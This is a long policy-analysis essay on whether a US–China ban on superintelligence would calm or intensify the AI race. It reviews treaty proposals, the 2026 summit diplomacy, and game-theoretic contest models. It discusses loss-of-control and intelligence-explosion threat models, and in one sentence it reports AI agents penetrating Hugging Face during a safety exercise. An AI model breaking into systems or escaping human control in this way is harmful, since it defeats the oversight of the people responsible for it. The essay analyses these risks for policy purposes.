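# Racing toward the threshold: US–China competition under a ban on superintelligence

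## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid and what it would leave open

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies aim to, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. Since 2025 researchers and campaigners have proposed that the two countries forbid superintelligence while leaving weaker AI legal. This would set a capability ceiling, a level above which neither country may develop AI. Most advocates want a ban because they fear that people would lose control of a superintelligent system. But a ban would also change the competition between the two countries, and there are two opposite views of how.

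A ceiling on AI capability might calm the race. If neither country may build the system that would let it win outright, a lead of a few months is worth less, and both can spend less and take more care. But a ceiling might also push both countries to race right up to it. Crossing it would still offer a decisive advantage, so each country would want to get as close as the rules allow in case the other crossed. Breakout, which means leaving the agreement openly or in secret to cross the ceiling first, would then be a short step from a legal position. Either outcome could happen, depending largely on where the ceiling is set and what it still permits.

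### Why a small lead could matter so much

Much of the fear of losing the race comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour. Skilled researchers are few, and training one takes years. A laboratory whose AI could do their work could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median forecasts for reaching this threshold range from 2028 to 2033.

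Each AI system might then be a better researcher than the last and build a still better successor. If each round took less time than the one before, the result would be a rapid run of AI progress called an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. That is a guess, since no one has observed this process. A shortage of chips might also slow the loop, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers.

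Rivals worry about an intelligence explosion because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If one country started the loop six months before the other, and the loop packed ten years of ordinary progress into those six months, the country behind would face an opponent with technology ten years ahead of its own. A lead large enough to let one state overpower or dictate terms to all others is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014).

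Whether AI could give a state that much power is disputed, but senior American officials talk as if it could. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). He said this in September 2026, about two weeks before a summit, and may have been speaking partly for effect. President Donald Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. The Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", for artificial intelligence of every kind, including chatbots. The proposals below use "superintelligence" in a different sense, and the similarity of the two terms has made the diplomacy of 2026 sound more ambitious than it was.

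Countries that want only to be safe can still end up racing. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms in reply, and both become less secure. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is most severe when attack is easier than defence and observers cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Telling them apart is hard with AI, because a data centre that serves ordinary customers looks much the same from the outside as one that trains a forbidden system. Inspectors under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would first have to work out what a given set of chips was being used for.

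The chip trade already follows this pattern to some extent. Washington restricts which chips China may buy in order to keep its lead, and China has responded by trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's remark on 20 November that Chinese orders were few even for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese firms may buy under licence. He thought China "probably many years behind" in chips, though a member of the administration that restricts their sale could be expected to say so.

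### Where the proposals draw the line

The shortest proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, consists of one sentence and a short preamble. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published it in October 2025. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The Statement draws the line at superintelligence itself, which makes the ban easy to understand and sign. But it includes no test for when a system is about to qualify, no inspections, and nothing on how rival governments would come to trust each other. Read literally, it would leave automated AI research legal until that research produced superintelligence. The signatories may well not intend this, but a treaty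 based on the Statement would have to settle the point.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, put the line much lower. They too want to prevent superintelligence, but they would halt progress before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research. They would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out). Their proposal would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone train a model below 10²² without approval.

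That upper limit is lower than the computation already used to train leading AI models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released later that year. The agreement would make it illegal to train either model again. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because no one knows how much computation leads to a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They would let the parties change the numbers during negotiations or afterwards.

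Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less restrictive over time. The MIRI draft would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations of the research ban, and this evidence is much less conclusive than a count of chips.

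Members could check compliance with the rest of the plan by tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive processors that only a few firms can make. Members' intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use and challenge inspections. Members would gather the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the factory. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each of the two would keep its own means of checking on the other. If countries stayed outside the agreement, members would use export controls and sanctions against them and would "disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

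Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover the whole world because they think anyone left out would catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together and left everyone else free, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures come from comparisons of models in 2025, and Scher and colleagues say the distance from the frontier to superintelligence is unclear. They acknowledge that a halt could last decades and would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspection and give up the American lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

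*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes a limit on AI capabilities that changes over time. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Plan A is also a detailed scenario of the years to come, but this time the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not act, and in 2040 if they do.

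In Plan A, the two governments together raise the ceiling on AI capabilities until AI comes near the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. They then halt for some years and lift the ceiling around 2040. While raising it, they hold back the discovery of better algorithms, require researchers to publish the ideas they do find, and let most of the progress come from additional computing power. The stock of chips therefore keeps growing through the whole period, which is very different from MIRI's arrangement. The deal is backed by a threat to destroy the data centres of a party that cheats. The scenario also includes a sketch of a much longer halt, called Plan S.

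The capability level at which Plan A would halt AI development is perhaps its most important feature for US–China competition. Plan A would allow AI about as able as the best human experts, presumably including the best AI researchers. Both countries would therefore have systems for several years that could begin an intelligence explosion if instructed to. MIRI's draft would stop them well short of that point, but they would forgo any medicines, products and scientific results that the stronger systems might have produced in the meantime. The Statement does not address this choice.

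### What both countries could still do

The proposals differ most over chips. The Statement does not limit making, buying or stockpiling them. Plan A depends on both countries building more. Under MIRI's agreement, factories could keep making chips, but the members would track every new one and restrict what its owner did with it.

Deployment, the use of existing AI systems, stays legal under all of these proposals. MIRI's researchers stress that companies could keep selling access to current models, including those too large to legally train again. For years, the best legal systems might therefore be ones trained before the agreement. Businesses and armies would compete on how well they used those systems, how many copies they could run and what machinery they connected to them.

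A capability ceiling would leave robots and weapons mostly unrestricted. The main components of the MIRI draft are chip controls, research restrictions and measures against proliferation, not arms limits. A country could build automated factories, drones and missile defences as fast as its budget allowed, provided that the AI inside them stayed below the ceiling and any new training followed the rules on computation.

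A ban on superintelligence would not by itself stop the US and Chinese militaries' current efforts to use AI. Frudd reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries can. A ban might even draw money toward these efforts if spending could no longer produce AI more capable than the ban allows.

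### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. None of the understandings announced by either government limits how capable an AI system may become.

At the May meeting in Beijing, the delegations discussed AI guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). This is the easiest kind of AI agreement for two rivals to reach, since neither gives anything up to the other. Bessent said in the same interview that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk at all. China soon confirmed that the two countries would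 hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

Expectations for that dialogue were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Any ceiling would need at least that agreement, because two governments cannot limit something they define differently.

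After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general. Around the same time, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

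The incident channel is the most concrete of these results, but experts who spoke to VOA before the November meeting said even that would take considerable work. Triolo expected that one trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. But each government would first need a domestic system that required its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A capability ceiling would require all of this as well as inspections, and each side would have much more to hide.

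Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He reasoned that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A ceiling would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up hope of taking it, and neither has shown much sign of wanting to.

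On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the dialogue. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. As summarised in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the speech concerned communication and testing. Bessent did not propose a ceiling, though shared testing methods could one day help inspectors enforce one.

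Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent remotely in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At APEC, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he allowed that "we have to watch it". By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

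The one new result from Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He distinguished this from the race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". The understanding covers how armies use AI and does not limit how capable either country makes its systems. According to VOA, it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness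 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

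## How a ban could slow the race by removing the decisive prize

American officials want to stay ahead because they think the winner would gain a decisive advantage. That belief gives a government reason to spend heavily for even a small lead and to drop any safety work that slows it down. One argument is that a ban on superintelligence would calm the race by removing this prize. A lead would then bring only gains such as better products, faster science and some military edge, and the follower could copy much of that.

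Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and that leap undermined a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leap would have to be sudden because a rival could match gradual gains. If AI instead spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity without being first. A ban that held AI to this gradual pattern would remove most of the penalty for coming second.

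A ban would also weaken the defensive motive for racing. Many people want their country to race because they fear what a rival would do with superintelligence, and a government that no longer expects its rival to get it has less need to get it first. This is the strongest form of the argument that a ban would slow the race, but it assumes that AI below the ban's ceiling gives no decisive advantage of its own, which is disputed, and that both governments expect the ceiling to hold.

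### Why a smaller prize makes rivals more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the link between the prize and recklessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Because precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

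In this model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins. Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks.

The effect can be large. Suppose two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, and capability varies over a range as wide as the range of safety levels. When enmity, *e*, is 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. When *e* is 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. If the teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the same fall in enmity helps less, cutting the risk from about 67 per cent to about 42 per cent. In that case, the leader reduces its precautions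 just enough to stay ahead of the other team.

Neither country could trust a ban without inspections, but inspections would give each country more information about the other's progress. That could make the race more dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The ban would therefore have to lower the stakes enough to outweigh the effect of the extra information.

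### When two states would rather pause

Armstrong and colleagues did not let a disaster be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped this restriction. They model two states, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and four quantities determine what each should do:

- the capability gap, written Δ, which is how far one state is ahead;
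- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race without a catastrophe receives 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, in units of the value of a safe win. At *C* = 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good, and both states suffer it whoever wins;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which covers doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

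A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. When two equal states compete at σ = 0.1, one that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Neither survey included a question about a race between two governments.

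From these pieces Roussel and colleagues calculate how costly a loss of control must be before pausing becomes a state's best choice. If its rival is pausing, a state should also pause when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1,

where *L* is its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The required cost falls as *W* falls, so a smaller winner's advantage always makes a pause easier to sustain. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing.

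Four situations can result. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefits of victory. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

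The table gives the cost of losing control, *C*, at which a state starts to prefer a pause when σ = 0.1. The last two rows are for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Situation | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states: pause if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal states: pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Follower: pause if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 2.2 |
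| Leader: pause even if the follower races | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose two equal states think losing control would be 1.2 times as bad as winning would be good. They are certain to race at *W* = 1, but at *W* = 0.7 they can settle on a pause if they trust each other. Lowering *W* may matter more when one state is well ahead, as many American officials believe the United States is. If both states put *C* at 3, the follower races at *W* = 1 while the leader waits, but both pause at *W* = 0.7.

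These results depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, equal states at *W* = 1 would need a *C* of 2.9 to keep a mutual pause, up from 1.6. More technological uncertainty makes a pause much easier to keep. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the 1.6 to about 0.8 and the 8.9 to about 2.2. This suggests that the position of the ceiling could matter as much as the ban itself, because countries stopped far below superintelligence would be much less sure that a sprint could succeed than countries stopped one step short of it.

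The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its model also differs from a lasting ban, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely and gains the winner's advantage. The ban itself does not reduce *W* either, since a state that broke it could still win the full prize. The model does support the claim that a smaller prize would make a pause easier to keep.

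*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, considers the case in which nobody builds superintelligence. It compares a state's gain from building alone (*G*) with its loss if the system destroys everyone (*D*). If the probability of doom is *p*, a state expects to lose by breaking a mutual pause once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *D*). The pause is therefore stable at a risk above 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Shrinking the prize also lowers this threshold.

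Work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is consistent with this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human cognitive work), the kind of certainty a ban would try to remove. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

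All of this depends on what leaders believe the risks are. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These show that scientists and the public are worried, but they are weaker evidence of what the people who would sign a treaty believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

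They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they think American technology companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat. If they are right, China would have to give up less under a ban than Washington assumes. But China could still feel compelled to start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

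### How doubt about the ban brings the spending back

The Tullock contest, a standard economic model named after Gordon Tullock, shows how much these expectations matter. Two equally able rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* therefore expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It should keep spending until one more unit of money raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Because the rivals are alike, they spend the same amount, *x* = *y* = *V*/4, and together use up half the value of the prize.

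To apply this to a ban, suppose, using invented numbers, that leadership in AI below the ceiling is worth 20 and superintelligence a further 80. Without a ban, the prize is 100 and each country spends 25. If there is a ban and both countries are certain it will last, they compete only for the 20 and each spends 5.

If the ban has a probability *q* of failing, and the country leading at the line would then take superintelligence, the prize becomes 20 + 80*q*, and each country spends a quarter of that. If both think the ban has a 50% chance of failing, each spends 15, and half the saving is lost. The ban's text is the same and neither country has broken it, so they spend more only because being near the line is valuable if the ban collapses.

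The two countries also have to share this confidence. If one is certain the ban will last, the other thinks it has an even chance of failing, and each knows what the other thinks, then the confident country is competing for a prize of 20 and the doubtful one for a prize of 60. When each makes its best response to the other, the confident country spends 3.75 and the doubtful one 11.25, so the doubtful country takes the lead three times out of four. If the ban then fails, the country that trusted it will probably be behind. Neither government would want to be the trusting one, which could push both towards doubt even if both would rather comply.

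The example is simpler than the real competition in several ways. It treats *q* as fixed, but a country with a long lead at the line might be more tempted to cross. It puts no limit on spending below the line, and in some models of capped contests a limit can make rivals spend more. The value of 20 for AI below the line may also be too low, particularly if the line is set high.

*q* might also rise over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Each year of algorithmic progress would then make the ban harder to enforce, unless the ban also slowed that research, as the MIRI draft would. If both governments foresaw this, they might start preparing for the ban's failure as soon as they signed it.

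### What a temporary ban leaves in place

Neither the Statement on Superintelligence nor Plan A proposes a permanent ban, and this is a serious objection to the argument that a ban would slow the race. When a temporary ban ends, countries can again compete for the decisive prize, and the one in the lead at that point has the best chance of winning it.

Suppose both countries in the contest above know that the ban will end in ten years and that the leader will then take superintelligence. If they discount future gains at 5 per cent a year, the 80 is worth about 49 today, and each spends about 17. This is less than the 25 each would spend with no ban, but far more than the 5 each would spend under a permanent one.

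Spending would probably be uneven over the ten years, and a ban might bring several calm years followed by a rush. A lead won in the first year might not last, because knowledge flows from the leader to the follower, so each country would do better to save its effort for the end. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar. Their model has each state choose only once, but they think that in a game played over time, pausing would stay rational until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from moving first.

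The way the ban ends could reduce the rush. If the two countries ended it together and built superintelligence in a joint project, neither would have a first-mover advantage to race for. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging rival teams and sharing discoveries for the same reason. Countries would also find it harder to prepare for an end that depends on a scientific judgement, as the Statement's does, than for a fixed date, though they might then compete to influence the judgement. Even a ban that only postponed the race would give researchers more time to work on safety, which could make a later race less dangerous.

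### Why winning the race might be a loss

Katzke and Futerman answer the objection differently. They argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, so a country that understood what it was racing for would not want to start, whether or not a ban had an end date. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of racing advocates that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

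A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's project would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not have noticed what is at stake, but then China would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time to spare for safety.

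If the project succeeded, its developers could lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, and developers would have the least time to check whether their control methods still worked during such a jump. Success could also destroy the political system it was supposed to protect, because the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own courts, legislature and army as over other countries.

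Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to one state, where higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

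Another of their examples shows how a government could understand the danger and race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. They think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, so they build it. If inspections brought the 20 per cent below 10, the same leaders would hold back. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example shows that a ban must convince each government that its own restraint will not hand the prize to the other.

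Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. It assumes that states want security above all, and it is weaker if they don't, since a leader who wanted dominance might accept more risk. A leader who expected to be in charge might also worry less than legislators and voters about the danger to domestic institutions. War is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, though they think either might risk it if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

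Katzke and Futerman also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI fairly easily, because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this would be harder if developers could train across many smaller sites or needed much less computation. It would also be harder under a high ceiling, where the biggest legal projects might look much like an illegal one.

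Fear of catastrophe does little to slow the race if it only makes victory less attractive. In the Tullock example, suppose that whoever builds superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of destroying both countries. If one of them is bound to build it anyway, both face the same danger whoever wins, and the prize for being first falls only from 100 to 85. Each country would still spend about 21. Fear of catastrophe helps much more if it convinces both governments that neither will build superintelligence, because then they have little to gain from being first to the threshold.

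## Why a limit can make rivals spend more: models of capped contests

A ban on superintelligence would shrink the prize and also stop both countries at the same level of AI capability. That shared limit could make them spend more, because it would hold back the stronger rival and give the weaker one a better chance. Economists have modeled this effect in lobbying and patent races, but only part of it applies to two governments under a ban.

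### When only the highest bid wins

In an all-pay auction every contestant pays its bid, and the highest bidder takes the prize. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), used this auction to model lobbyists, who do not usually get their money back when a politician favours someone else. They noted that it also suits research contests, where both laboratories pay for their experiments but only one gets the patent.

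Suppose the stronger of two contestants values the prize at 10 and the weaker one values it at 6. Each has to bid unpredictably, because a rival who could predict a bid would bid slightly more and win. In Che and Gale's solution, the stronger contestant is equally likely to choose any bid between 0 and 6, so it spends 3 on average. The weaker one bids nothing 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses a bid in the same way, so it spends 1.8 on average. Together they spend 4.8, and the stronger contestant wins 70 per cent of the time.

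The weaker contestant often stays out because its opponent could always bid 6 and be sure of winning. A cap of 2.9 removes that option, so the weaker contestant can match any bid its opponent makes and win half the time. Half of a prize worth 6 is 3, slightly more than 2.9, so it always bids the maximum. The stronger contestant has to do the same or lose. Together they spend 5.8, about a fifth more than without the cap.

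| Cap on each bid | Stronger side spends (average) | Weaker side spends (average) | Total | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 70% |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Total spending rises only if the cap is between 2.4 and 3. A higher cap leaves average spending unchanged, and a lower one reduces it. For any two values *v*₁ and *v*₂, with *v*₁ the larger, a cap *m* raises the total when

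*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/4*v*₁ < *m* < *v*₂/2.

This range shrinks as the contestants become more alike. If both valued the prize at 10, they would spend a total of 10 without a cap, and no cap could raise that. Even in a very unequal contest, a cap cannot quite double the total.

Unequal costs have the same effect as unequal values. A country that values the prize as much as its rival does, but pays two-thirds more for each step of progress, would bid like the weaker contestant in the example. China may be in a similar position while the United States restricts the chips it can buy, although the size of its disadvantage is a guess.

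The table doesn't show how often contestants bid exactly the cap, which matters for a ceiling on AI. With a cap of 4, average spending is the same as with no cap, but the stronger contestant bids exactly 4 two-thirds of the time and the weaker one does so 40 per cent of the time. With a cap below 3, both always bid the cap, even when it is low enough to cut total spending. A limit on AI could therefore reduce total spending on the race and still bring both rivals right up to the limit.

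The stronger contestant has good reason to oppose a cap of 2.9, because its expected gain, after subtracting its bid, falls from 4 to 2.1, while the weaker one's rises from 0 to 0.1. American officials who want to keep their lead would presumably oppose a cap for a similar reason.

These results depend on the highest bidder winning everything. In the Tullock contest, where spending more only improves a contestant's odds of winning, a cap does not raise total spending. With the same values of 10 and 6, the two contestants would spend 3.75 in total without a cap. A cap of 2 would hold back the stronger one and lead the weaker one to raise its spending from about 1.41 to 1.46, but the total would fall to 3.46. So a cap is more likely to backfire if a small lead in AI decides everything, as people who fear an intelligence explosion believe. If AI brings gradual gains that a rival can match, a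 cap should reduce spending.

A cap can also draw in newcomers. Without one, only the two contestants who value the prize most will bid. Suppose a third values it at 5.7. With a cap of 1.8, all three would find it worthwhile to bid, and they would spend 5.4 in total, more than the 4.8 spent without a cap. With only two contestants, the same cap would have cut spending to 3.6. This is another reason for an AI agreement to include more countries than the United States and China, since a lower limit is easier for others to reach.

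Some evidence of this comes from American politics. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* compares US states that limited contributions from political action committees, the organisations through which interest groups fund candidates. It reports that mild limits increased the number of committees, while very strict ones reduced it. Che and Gale noted that spending on congressional races had doubled since Congress introduced contribution limits in the 1970s. They did not consider this proof, because much else had changed and donors had found ways around the limits.

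### When the limit leaks

Che and Gale assumed that nobody could exceed the cap at any price. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a 2006 comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, pointed out that real limits can be exceeded at an extra cost. Israel fined Ehud Barak's party $3.2 million for breaking campaign-finance rules in the 1999 election, which Barak won. American universities that could not pay athletes more built them expensive locker rooms instead.

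If that extra cost is the same for both contestants, the perverse effect disappears. The contestant willing to bear the higher total cost, including penalties, still makes the higher bid, so the stronger one can outspend its rival as it could without a limit. Total costs and each side's chance of winning don't change, but bids fall because some of the money goes to penalties or less efficient ways of competing.

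If contestants may bid more than 2.9 but must pay a penalty of 1 for every extra unit, their total costs stay at 4.8, while their bids fall to about 4.2. The stronger contestant still wins 70 per cent of the time. It breaks the limit in slightly more than half of all contests, and the weaker one does so in about 31 per cent. Violations this frequent may be tolerable in campaign finance, but they would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, where a single violation could be enough. A leaky ban avoids raising total spending only because the stronger country can still win by breaking it.

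In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) accepted this result for contestants with equal costs. But they showed that even a soft limit can raise total costs if it hurts the stronger contestant more than the weaker one. They called such a change an "equalizing shift". Whether one occurs depends on the kind of penalty.

Suppose both contestants value the prize at 10, but the weaker one pays two-thirds more for each unit it bids. Without a cap, their costs total 6. A fine for exceeding the cap doesn't change this total, because the contestant that raises money more cheaply also pays the fine more easily. A penalty that money cannot cover, such as prison, can reduce the stronger contestant's advantage. If it costs each contestant 1 for every unit bid above 2.9, total costs rise to about 6.8.

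Governments that break an arms agreement face penalties of both kinds. A richer country can absorb the cost of sanctions more easily, but its wealth does not reduce the risk of an attack on its data centres. Che and Gale's reasoning suggests that threats such as attack could make the weaker country more hopeful and the competition more intense, unless they are severe enough to stop violations altogether.

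A limit on only one way of competing can also cause an equalizing shift. If a cap on money binds only the better fund-raiser, that contestant has to switch to other methods, while its opponent does not. Both then compete harder, and total costs rise. A limit on computing power might have the same effect, because the United States has better access to advanced chips and so has more to lose.

### Reasons to expect a cap to save money

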